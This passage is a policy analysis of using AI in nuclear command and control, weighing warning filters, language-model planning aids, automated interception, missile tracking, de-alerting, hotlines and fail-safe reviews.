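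No nuclear-armed state is likely to allow such access. According to Vaddi, how countries are putting AI into their armed forces is a well-kept secret, and they have good reason for this. An inspector who learned how a warning model separates missiles from debris would also learn how to fool it. Someone who saw how launch orders travel would know which links to attack. Either discovery could weaken confidence in a second strike, so an inspection could reduce the stability it was meant to improve.

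Governments also disagree in principle about verification. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 170 to 2 to set up an expert group on verifying nuclear disarmament, which plans to first meet in 2027. Russia told the committee that it would not take part and that the group's work would carry no authority in later negotiations, because verification should follow from the terms of a specific agreement. China, speaking about another resolution, said that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and allow for differences between countries' forces and policies.

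The lack of verification matters less for some promises than for others. A state gains little by secretly letting a computer decide to start a nuclear war. It also gains nothing from a rival's false alarm, so both sides have reasons to make warning systems more reliable, even without inspection. Verification would matter more for a promise not to use AI to hunt for mobile missiles, because a state that secretly broke it might gain a real advantage.

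### What states can still check or exchange

Definitions would be a practical place to start, and governments could discuss them without revealing secrets. They could avoid the dispute over what counts as artificial intelligence by describing what a system does. For example, they could agree that no software may send a valid launch order until a named person has acted. That rule would apply equally to a simple relay from the 1980s and a new language model. A separate rule could cover programs that discard warning data and state whether an officer must be able to see what was rejected. The United States and China could try this in the AI dialogue they announced in September 2026, since they have already agreed on one sentence.

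Other states can compare a state's published doctrine with its exercises, budgets and later statements, though doctrine can't prove what the state does in secret. The change in the American wording between 2022 and 2026 is visible only because both versions are public. Kimball proposes that nuclear-armed states report regularly to a standing group of government experts on how they use AI in nuclear command and what they do to limit the risks. These reports would probably be bland at first, but a government would have to find out what AI its own armed forces were using in order to write one.

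Kimball would also keep warning software physically disconnected from launch equipment, and would bar AI-assisted software from selecting nuclear targets. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. A physical separation is easier to demonstrate than the behaviour of a program, because an engineer can trace the cables. A state could show a rival the layout at one site or on a mock-up, though this would prove nothing about its other sites. The separation seems compatible with McGuire's wish for AI in early warning. Kimball and McGuire would probably disagree more about using AI in planning, which includes target selection.

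Experts could also discuss testing practices in general terms. They could compare how they test software on unfamiliar events, whether they train crews on cases where the software is confidently wrong, and who must approve updates. They would not have to share test results or real sensor data. Even if a government exaggerated how careful it was, its rival could still copy a good method, which would make the rival less likely to start a war by mistake.

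States could also notify each other of incidents. In November 1979, test data caused a false alarm and American fighters took off. A Soviet officer who saw them would not have known the cause. A prompt message saying that a warning system had failed and the aircraft were returning could keep the other side from raising an alarm of its own. The message would reveal a weakness, and in a severe crisis the other side might suspect a trick. It would be easier to believe if the two governments had exchanged such messages in calmer times and if satellites showed the aircraft landing.

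## How can a government weigh a faster system against the alternatives?

A government usually has to decide whether to buy a particular system, such as a radar filter or planning tool, and general arguments about whether AI makes nuclear war more likely aren't enough to decide that. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2025), for example, says commercial technology could increase confidence in warnings but could also create new vulnerabilities in nuclear forces. Both can be true, because different systems would cause them. Six questions help to tell those systems apart.

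| Question | Answer in the system's favour | Answer against it |
|---|---|---|
| Which delay does it remove? | Time that staff spend copying data or chasing false tracks | A second check, or time in which diplomats could talk |
| Who receives the saved time? | The leader, for deliberation | The launch schedule |
| What happens if it errs, and can anyone reverse the action? | Officers notice and correct the mistake | Missiles leave their silos |
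| How will a rival read it? | As protection for its owner's forces | As preparation for a first strike |
| Can its owner test it and switch it off? | Yes, and the crew can work without it | Only in simulation, and the crew has forgotten the old method |
| Could its owner get the same security without more speed? | No, or only at great cost | Yes |

The question about delay comes first because armed forces tend to treat all delay as waste. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that one panellist at a February 2026 roundtable argued that slowness can calm a crisis, because diplomats and other human channels move more slowly than machines and with more restraint. A ten-minute delay is worth removing if a clerk spends it retyping coordinates, but perhaps not if an ally might telephone in that time.

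Before a government buys a faster system, it can decide who will get the time the system saves. For instance, its procedures could keep the deadline for a president's decision the same even when the briefing ends early, so that the president has longer to decide.

A government should reject any system whose mistake could cause a nuclear launch before a person with independent information could stop it, however well the system performs in tests. For other systems, it has to use judgement to weigh the answers, and it may reasonably accept a poor answer to one question if the others are good enough.

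### Lin's conditions and the Federation's tests

Lin gives six conditions of his own, each of which makes a nuclear use of AI less risky:

- Mistakes would have small consequences.
- Companies are already pursuing something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
- People can check the output against clear facts.
- The rest of the system can work without the AI.
- Some independent mechanism can limit the damage from a failure.

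He says that no common scale exists for comparing these conditions, but that a use makes more sense the more of them it meets.

Much of Lin's list overlaps with the six questions. The condition about companies is a useful addition, because civilian users will already have discovered some of the ways a product fails. The main difference is that Lin's conditions leave out the effect on a rival. Software that tracks another country's mobile missiles is a much greater danger to strategic stability than automatic defence of a ship, yet it could meet more of the conditions. A peacetime mistake would do little harm, companies already sell software that finds vehicles in satellite images, analysts have time to review the output, a clear photograph can often confirm a sighting, and the analysts could return to their old methods if the software broke. Automatic defence of a ship meets fewer conditions,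 since the crew has no time to review anything and a mistake can kill people.

Lin knows this, since one of his own scenarios is AI that locates submarines and so makes a disarming strike more tempting. But his conditions deal with the risks from a state's own errors. He treats the fear of a rival's AI as a separate problem that would need an international agreement, which he thinks nobody could verify. He leaves out a simpler option, in which a state decides by itself not to track a rival's missiles because the rival would respond by preparing to launch sooner.

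Lin also argues that a government can't judge AI apart from the forces that use it. A state that got rid of its silo missiles would not need to launch them on warning, so a false alarm would be less dangerous whatever software the state used. Lin takes no position on whether a state should give up these missiles, but the example shows why a government should compare a faster system with a change in its forces as well as with a slower version of that system.

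*Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by a policy fellow, concentrates on testing. Evaluators would measure how often a model confidently makes things up, using data like those it would process in service. They would also study how far operators defer to it, and attack the software and its operators with known hacking methods. Five bodies, including Strategic Command and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, would write the testing standard. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office would then apply it. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves requirements and trade-offs for the American arsenal.

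These tests would show whether a system works and how people use it, but not whether the country needs it or how a rival would respond. The memo warns that tracking other countries' nuclear forces could set off an arms race, but none of its proposed tests would detect that risk, and a very good tracking system would pass them all. It is also awkward for Strategic Command to judge tools it wants to use, so someone outside the command should be able to refuse approval.

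Other work from the same organisation fills some of these gaps. After its 2025 workshop, the Federation of American Scientists recommended that officials first ask whether a change in doctrine, a reorganisation or a simpler technical upgrade would achieve as much as AI with less risk. Its 2026 roundtable report adds a rule against "function creep". A tool approved for support work would need new tests and a new approval before it could be used for riskier decision work.

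### A filter for false missile tracks

The filter that Agahi describes would discard radar and satellite tracks that don't come from missiles. There is no reason for operators to keep spending time on debris and noise, and the warning team could use the time saved on the remaining tracks.

Wrongly discarding a real missile is harder to catch than letting debris through, because officers examine the tracks that the filter passes but may never see the ones it discards. Suppose the filter wrongly discards 1% of real missiles, at random. It would hide a single missile once in 100 times, but it would almost certainly not hide an attack by ten missiles, since the chance of discarding all ten would be 1 in 100 billion billion. However, if all ten were of a new type that the filter had never learned to recognise, it could hide the whole attack.

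A simple design change addresses most of this. The filter can move doubtful tracks to a second screen instead of deleting them, and a separate line can still carry the unfiltered data to at least one command post.

Austin Long, a former deputy director for strategic stability on the US Joint Staff, argues in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists that the risk of a false alarm from AI in early warning is "likely modest" compared with the risk from today's semi-automated system. He gives no figures, and his comparison doesn't cover missed attacks. Engineers could check for both false alarms and missed attacks by running the filter beside the existing system for a year or two, without letting it influence that system, and comparing the results. If the filter discarded none of 300 real launches of kinds absent from its training data, they could be about 95% confident that it misses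 fewer than 1% of such launches.

The filter poses little threat to a rival and could benefit it, because an American false alarm would harm the rival too. Ordinary rules and more staff could do some of the filtering, but probably not as the number of tracks grows.

A government should adopt the filter, provided that it sorts tracks without deleting them. This recommendation would change if, in a trial, the filter rejected real launches that officers had recognised.

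### A language model that drafts nuclear response options

A language model could save hours of drafting in a slow crisis, when a president asks for something that isn't in the plans. But staff also argue during those hours and notice what they have left out, so using the model would remove a check on their work.

Participants in the 2025 workshop put planning among the higher-risk uses of AI, while Long puts it towards the safer end. They probably have different tasks in mind. Long's example is calculating routes for bombers, which staff can check against fuel, distance and the known positions of radars. No similar facts can show whether a limited nuclear strike is better than a blockade. Long is more cautious about decision aids. He imagines replacing the binder of reference material that American presidents have now with a tablet, then with a program that guesses what the president wants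 to know, and finally with one that recommends a course of action. He thinks each step could be reasonable but is probably riskier than the one before.

*AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026) makes the strongest case for going further. Peters, who works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, wants a model that estimates how an enemy would react to each option, though humans would still decide. He imagines an American conventional attack on a Chinese naval base on Hainan island. The model might give a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance that China would do nothing, a 10% chance that it would destroy the base in Guam with a nuclear weapon, and a 2% chance of a nuclear strike on Hawaii.

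Peters argues that if AI can predict such reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it. That conditional claim is right, but nobody knows how to show that AI predicts them better. The invented forecast puts the chance of a nuclear response at 12%. If that figure were correct, 24 such attacks in a row would have about a 5% chance of drawing no nuclear response, so commanders would need to see roughly that many pass without one before they had good reason to think the figure too high. If it were too low, they might learn that from a nuclear response to the first attack.

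Human forecasts of nuclear war are just as hard to check, and Peters could fairly say that planners have to rely on something. However, a commander who hears "I think they would probably hold back" knows it is a guess, but may mistake a table of percentages for a measurement. Language models have also given inconsistent answers in simulated crises, so a second run might produce a different table.

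A rival couldn't see the software and might assume it was more dangerous than it was. Workshop participants warned that states may imagine an adversary has connected automated launches to its early-warning systems. The owner could switch the model off, but only if its staff could still write options themselves.

A government could get much of the benefit of a faster system by preparing more options in peacetime, when staff have weeks to check them. A model could help, for instance by looking for courses of action the planners missed. Shanahan wants national security leaders to require disclosure whenever anyone uses generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options, and that requirement should apply to peacetime work too.

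A government should therefore keep language models out of drafting and forecasting during a real nuclear crisis, but allow them in peacetime planning. Good evidence from exercises could reverse this recommendation. Organisers would give only some teams a model, put all teams under realistic time pressure, and plant errors in the intelligence and the drafts. If the teams with a model caught more errors and left out fewer good options, the case for using one in a crisis would be much stronger.

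### Automated interception of incoming missiles

When a ship is under missile attack, the main delay is human reaction time, which can be longer than the time the ship has. A faster system gives the ship more time to defend itself. It can also help political leaders, because they are under less pressure to respond if the missile is stopped before it does any damage.

The serious error is shooting down an airliner or a friendly aircraft, which nobody can reverse. Commanders can greatly reduce this risk by limiting when the automatic mode is on. Suppose a system near a busy air route mistakes 1 in 100,000 airliners for a missile, and 500 pass within range each day. If the automatic mode is always on, the system will fire at an airliner about once every 200 days on average. If commanders switch it on for only ten hours a year, that will happen about once every 480 years. Airlines would probably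 also avoid the area during an attack, which would reduce the risk further.

A ship's automated missile defense is easier to test than any system that deals with nuclear decisions. Crews can fire at target drones and count the hits, and they can return to manual control if the software malfunctions. Stronger shelters, decoys and dispersed forces provide some of the same protection without software, and they still work if a sensor misses the missile. But they can't save a ship from a missile that is already close.

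How threatening a defensive system looks to a rival depends on its size, even if the software is almost identical. A gun that protects one ship or command post can't stop a retaliatory strike on the owner's cities. Thousands of interceptors covering a whole country might stop one, so the rival could respond by adding warheads or launching earlier.

Automated interception is therefore worth having for local defence, provided that there are limits on where and when it operates and that it has no authority to strike the missile's launch point. It would not be worth having if it could not reliably recognise civilian aircraft in the area it protects, or if its owner built enough interceptors to threaten a rival's second strike.

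### Continuous tracking of an opponent's mobile missiles

Tracking shortens the time between seeing a missile launcher and being able to hit it. That delay protects the opponent's missiles. With a shorter delay, the attacker can strike sooner, and the opponent has less time to decide because it can no longer count on having launchers left if it waits. Shanahan calls continuous monitoring of other states' nuclear forces "especially destabilizing" for this reason.

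The best argument for tracking is that it could save lives if a nuclear war began anyway. Suppose an opponent has 100 missiles that would each destroy a city, and tracking allows a state to destroy 60 of them before they fire. The state would lose 40 cities instead of 100. On average, tracking would reduce its losses as long as it multiplied the chance of war by less than 2.5 (100 / 40).

But the opponent can respond by preparing to fire at the first sign of an attack, and tracking might then catch only 20 missiles. The country would then lose 80 cities in a war, and tracking would do more harm than good if it made war more than 1.25 times as likely. This calculation leaves out the opponent's dead and the risk that a false alarm leads the opponent to fire when no attack is coming, both of which weaken the case for tracking.

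Missile defence can also be a reason to track an opponent's launchers. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* traces the phrase "left of launch", meaning action before a missile leaves the ground, to a 2014 American memo on missile defence. It reports that the military is increasingly adding AI to the systems that predict a launch. Officials may sincerely regard this as defence, but an opponent whose launchers are being tracked can't distinguish it from preparation for a first strike.

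The owner could test the software on its own launchers, but not on an opponent's wartime decoys and hiding places. An opponent could not confirm that the owner had switched the software off, and might also get better at hiding its launchers. Participants in the 2025 workshop suggested that China could predict and track American sensors and move its missiles to avoid them. The owner would then have paid for the satellites and gained little.

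A government that only wants warning of a possible attack can photograph the garrisons every few hours to see whether the launchers have left. It needs to track the launchers continuously only if it might want to destroy them.

The better choice is to keep taking periodic photographs of nuclear launchers and reject continuous tracking. This would be hard to apply perfectly, because a navy has good reasons to track the conventional missiles that threaten its ships, and the same satellites could see both. Still, continuous coverage would take dozens of radar satellites, which other countries can count. Continuous tracking would be the better choice if there were good evidence that it would catch most of the missiles before they fired and that the opponent would not respond by preparing to launch sooner. An opponent would probably show that restraint only if it also had submarines that could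 retaliate. Tracking would then be less dangerous, but it would also save fewer cities, because the submarines could still fire.

### Forces and communications that can wait

Participants in the 2025 workshop observed that governments can give themselves more time to decide in several ways, some less risky than adding AI. The most reliable is to have weapons that an enemy can't destroy in a first strike. For most large nuclear states, this means submarines at sea or mobile land-based missiles.

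The alternatives are expensive. The United States expects to spend nearly $1 trillion over a decade on operating, maintaining and modernising its nuclear forces, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and a poorer state may not be able to afford a quiet submarine. A state could also lose a submarine and all its warheads to one accident or lucky attack. Crews who move missiles on public roads have to protect them from theft and crashes, and sending the missiles out in a crisis can look like preparation for war.

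These forces are useless if nobody can give them orders. Buried cables, airborne command posts and spare radio links would let a president wait without fear of losing the chance to respond. AI could help find routes for launch orders through a damaged network, a use that Long puts at the lower end of the risk scale.

A state that fears losing contact with its forces in the first half-hour has a much stronger reason to act early than one whose command system is built to work through weeks of nuclear war. A rival may still see such a system as a sign that its owner plans to fight a nuclear war. For a state that already has submarines, better communications are probably the best purchase on this list, because without them the submarines don't relieve the pressure on the leader to act early.

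### Ending reliance on launch on warning

A government can also decide not to fire its silo missiles on sensor reports alone. This requires no new equipment or agreement, but it does require different exercises, because a president who has only rehearsed quick decisions is likely to make one.

A state that waits to confirm an attack before retaliating could lose the missiles that the attack destroys. Suppose a state has 400 warheads in silos and 500 on submarines at sea. If it launches on warning, it can retaliate with all 900. If it waits, it may have only 500 left. Few attackers would be deterred by 900 warheads but not by 500, so this state gives up very little by waiting. A state with 30 warheads in silos and nothing at sea might lose everything, and asking it to wait would be unreasonable until it had a safer way to keep some of its weapons.

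Defenders of prompt launch reasonably argue that an attacker should never be sure of finding missiles in the silos. But a government can keep most of that uncertainty without relying on launch on warning, because the missiles could still launch and the attacker could not be certain that the president would wait. Silos also use up an attacker's warheads, even if the missiles inside never launch. At two warheads per silo, attacking 400 silos would take 800 warheads.

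Another argument for prompt launch is that a president might want to destroy missiles the enemy had held back for a second attack. This is a serious reason to want some weapons that can act quickly after a real attack, but it does little to justify firing before anyone has confirmed that the attack is real.

### De-alerting and the race to re-alert

De-alerting goes further by making reversible physical changes to nuclear weapons so that launching them takes longer. Crews could put heavy barriers on top of silo lids, remove batteries or guidance units, or store the warheads somewhere else. Under one proposal, restoring a missile would take 24 hours, which would rule out launching on a false warning.

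In 1991, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev set a partial precedent by taking their countries' strategic bombers off alert and storing the bombers' nuclear weapons, without first negotiating a treaty. Bombers were the easiest place to start because they are slow and their crews can turn back.

The main objection to taking missiles off alert is that a crisis could start a race to put them back on. Suppose two states each need 24 hours to do this. If one starts in secret, and the other notices six hours later and starts at once, there will be six hours in which only the first state's missiles are ready. Fear of being second gives both a reason to start early, and each would see the other's preparations as a threat. A leader who held off to keep things calm might be left exposed.

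The design can reduce this danger. Satellites can detect a crane lifting a barrier off a silo, so the gap might shrink from hours to minutes. Guidance units are easier to hide, so removing them is a poor choice unless inspectors are present. The two sides should also need about the same time to restore their missiles, because a state that takes 24 hours would feel pressed to start before one that takes 12.

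The most important factor is whether both states keep submarines at sea ready to retaliate. If they do, a six-hour lead in readying silo missiles gains very little. De-alerting silo missiles is therefore fairly safe for a country with secure submarines, but dangerous for a country that has no other deterrent.

The United States should first end its reliance on launch on warning. This would remove much of the same danger as de-alerting, without creating a race to put weapons back on alert in a crisis. However, a frightened president could reverse the policy in a moment, while a 24-hour delay built into the weapons' readiness could not be undone during a 30-minute warning. If exercises showed that leaders kept choosing to launch on warning despite the policy, de-alerting would be worth its extra risks.

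### Hotlines and shared warning data

A rival can sometimes explain an ambiguous event faster than any sensor can. Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963, which they set up after slow messages made the Cuban missile crisis harder to manage.

A call to the other government is most useful for accidents, tests and launches by third countries. It is much less useful for deciding whether a suspected attack is real, because an attacker would deny it as firmly as an innocent government would. The other side may also refuse to answer, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when his American counterpart tried to call after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

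Sharing warning data offers more than a denial, because officers from both countries can look at the same evidence. The United States and Russia tried this when they feared that computers might misread the year 2000 and produce false warnings. They opened a joint centre at Peterson Air Force Base in Colorado on 30 December 1999 and closed it on 15 January 2000. By 31 December, sensors had detected Russian missile launches, and American officers could ask Russian officers in the same building about them.

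The centre worked under easy conditions, because both governments knew the date of the danger in advance and neither suspected the other of causing it. They agreed in 2000 to build a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened.

Either government could feed false data to such a centre, and each might worry about revealing what its sensors can see. The risk of false data is manageable if officers treat the shared data as one more source and never as a replacement for their own. To limit what they reveal, the governments could share processed reports, such as the time and place of a launch, and keep the raw readings secret. The warning also has to reach the radar crews. Russia had received notice of the Norwegian research rocket in 1995, but its crews raised the alarm anyway.

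None of this would help a president much in the last few minutes of an apparent attack, but it could stop some alarms from reaching that point, and it costs far less than a new submarine.

### Fail-safe reviews

Governments can also look for dangers in the forces they already have. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* describes fail-safe reviews as independent, periodic examinations of whether nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. These reviews need no treaty because each state reviews its own systems.

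The reviewers can consider more than locks and software. *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) lists options including limits on a president's sole authority to order a launch, changes in the mix of nuclear forces, and equipment to destroy a missile in flight if it was launched by mistake. Such equipment would make that mistake partly reversible, but it would also give an enemy a reason to steal the destruct signal, since imitating it might stop a genuine retaliation.

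The United States held its first such review in the early 1990s, when a commission led by former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick set out more than 50 steps. Nobody repeated it for about three decades. According to the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe*, former senator Sam Nunn, who had pressed for the Kirkpatrick review, proposed in March 2020 that all nuclear-armed states conduct one. Congress ordered a new American review in December 2021.

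According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The Fail-Safe Review*, the new review covered the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, nuclear command and communications, and the systems that warn of and assess an attack. Its aims included preventing a launch on a false warning. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* reports that the reviewers finished in 2024 and briefed Congress. It lists no findings, so it doesn't show how much attention they gave to AI or what the Pentagon has changed as a result.

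AI makes these reviews harder. Isabelle Williams of the Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgement remains central, and that engineers can test a technology adequately before it is used. None of these assumptions is safe for a large machine-learning model. She also points out that AI affects many connected systems at once, including intelligence and conventional targeting, so reviewers who looked only at formal nuclear command would miss much of its effect.

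Regular reviews would also have to come much more often. The two American reviews finished about 32 years apart, while the Pentagon now wants to be able to use the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. A major update or a new use should trigger at least a limited review.

Reviewers would also have to examine how the staff have changed. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment, in another paper for the Federation of American Scientists, notes reports of people whose behaviour changed after they interacted with AI systems. He thinks the American programme that checks the reliability of people who work with nuclear weapons will need a wider scope. Lin thinks AI could help the same programme by flagging worrying financial or personal records for a human to examine. Someone would also have to check that software, because its mistakes could end a reliable officer's career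 or leave an unreliable person with access to a nuclear weapon.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative and its partners have held workshops on fail-safe reviews with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. A government can keep a review's results secret and still fix the problems it finds. But secrecy also makes the results easy to ignore, so the reviewers should at least report to somebody who doesn't run the nuclear forces. In the United States that can be Congress, but it is less clear who could fill that role in China or Russia.
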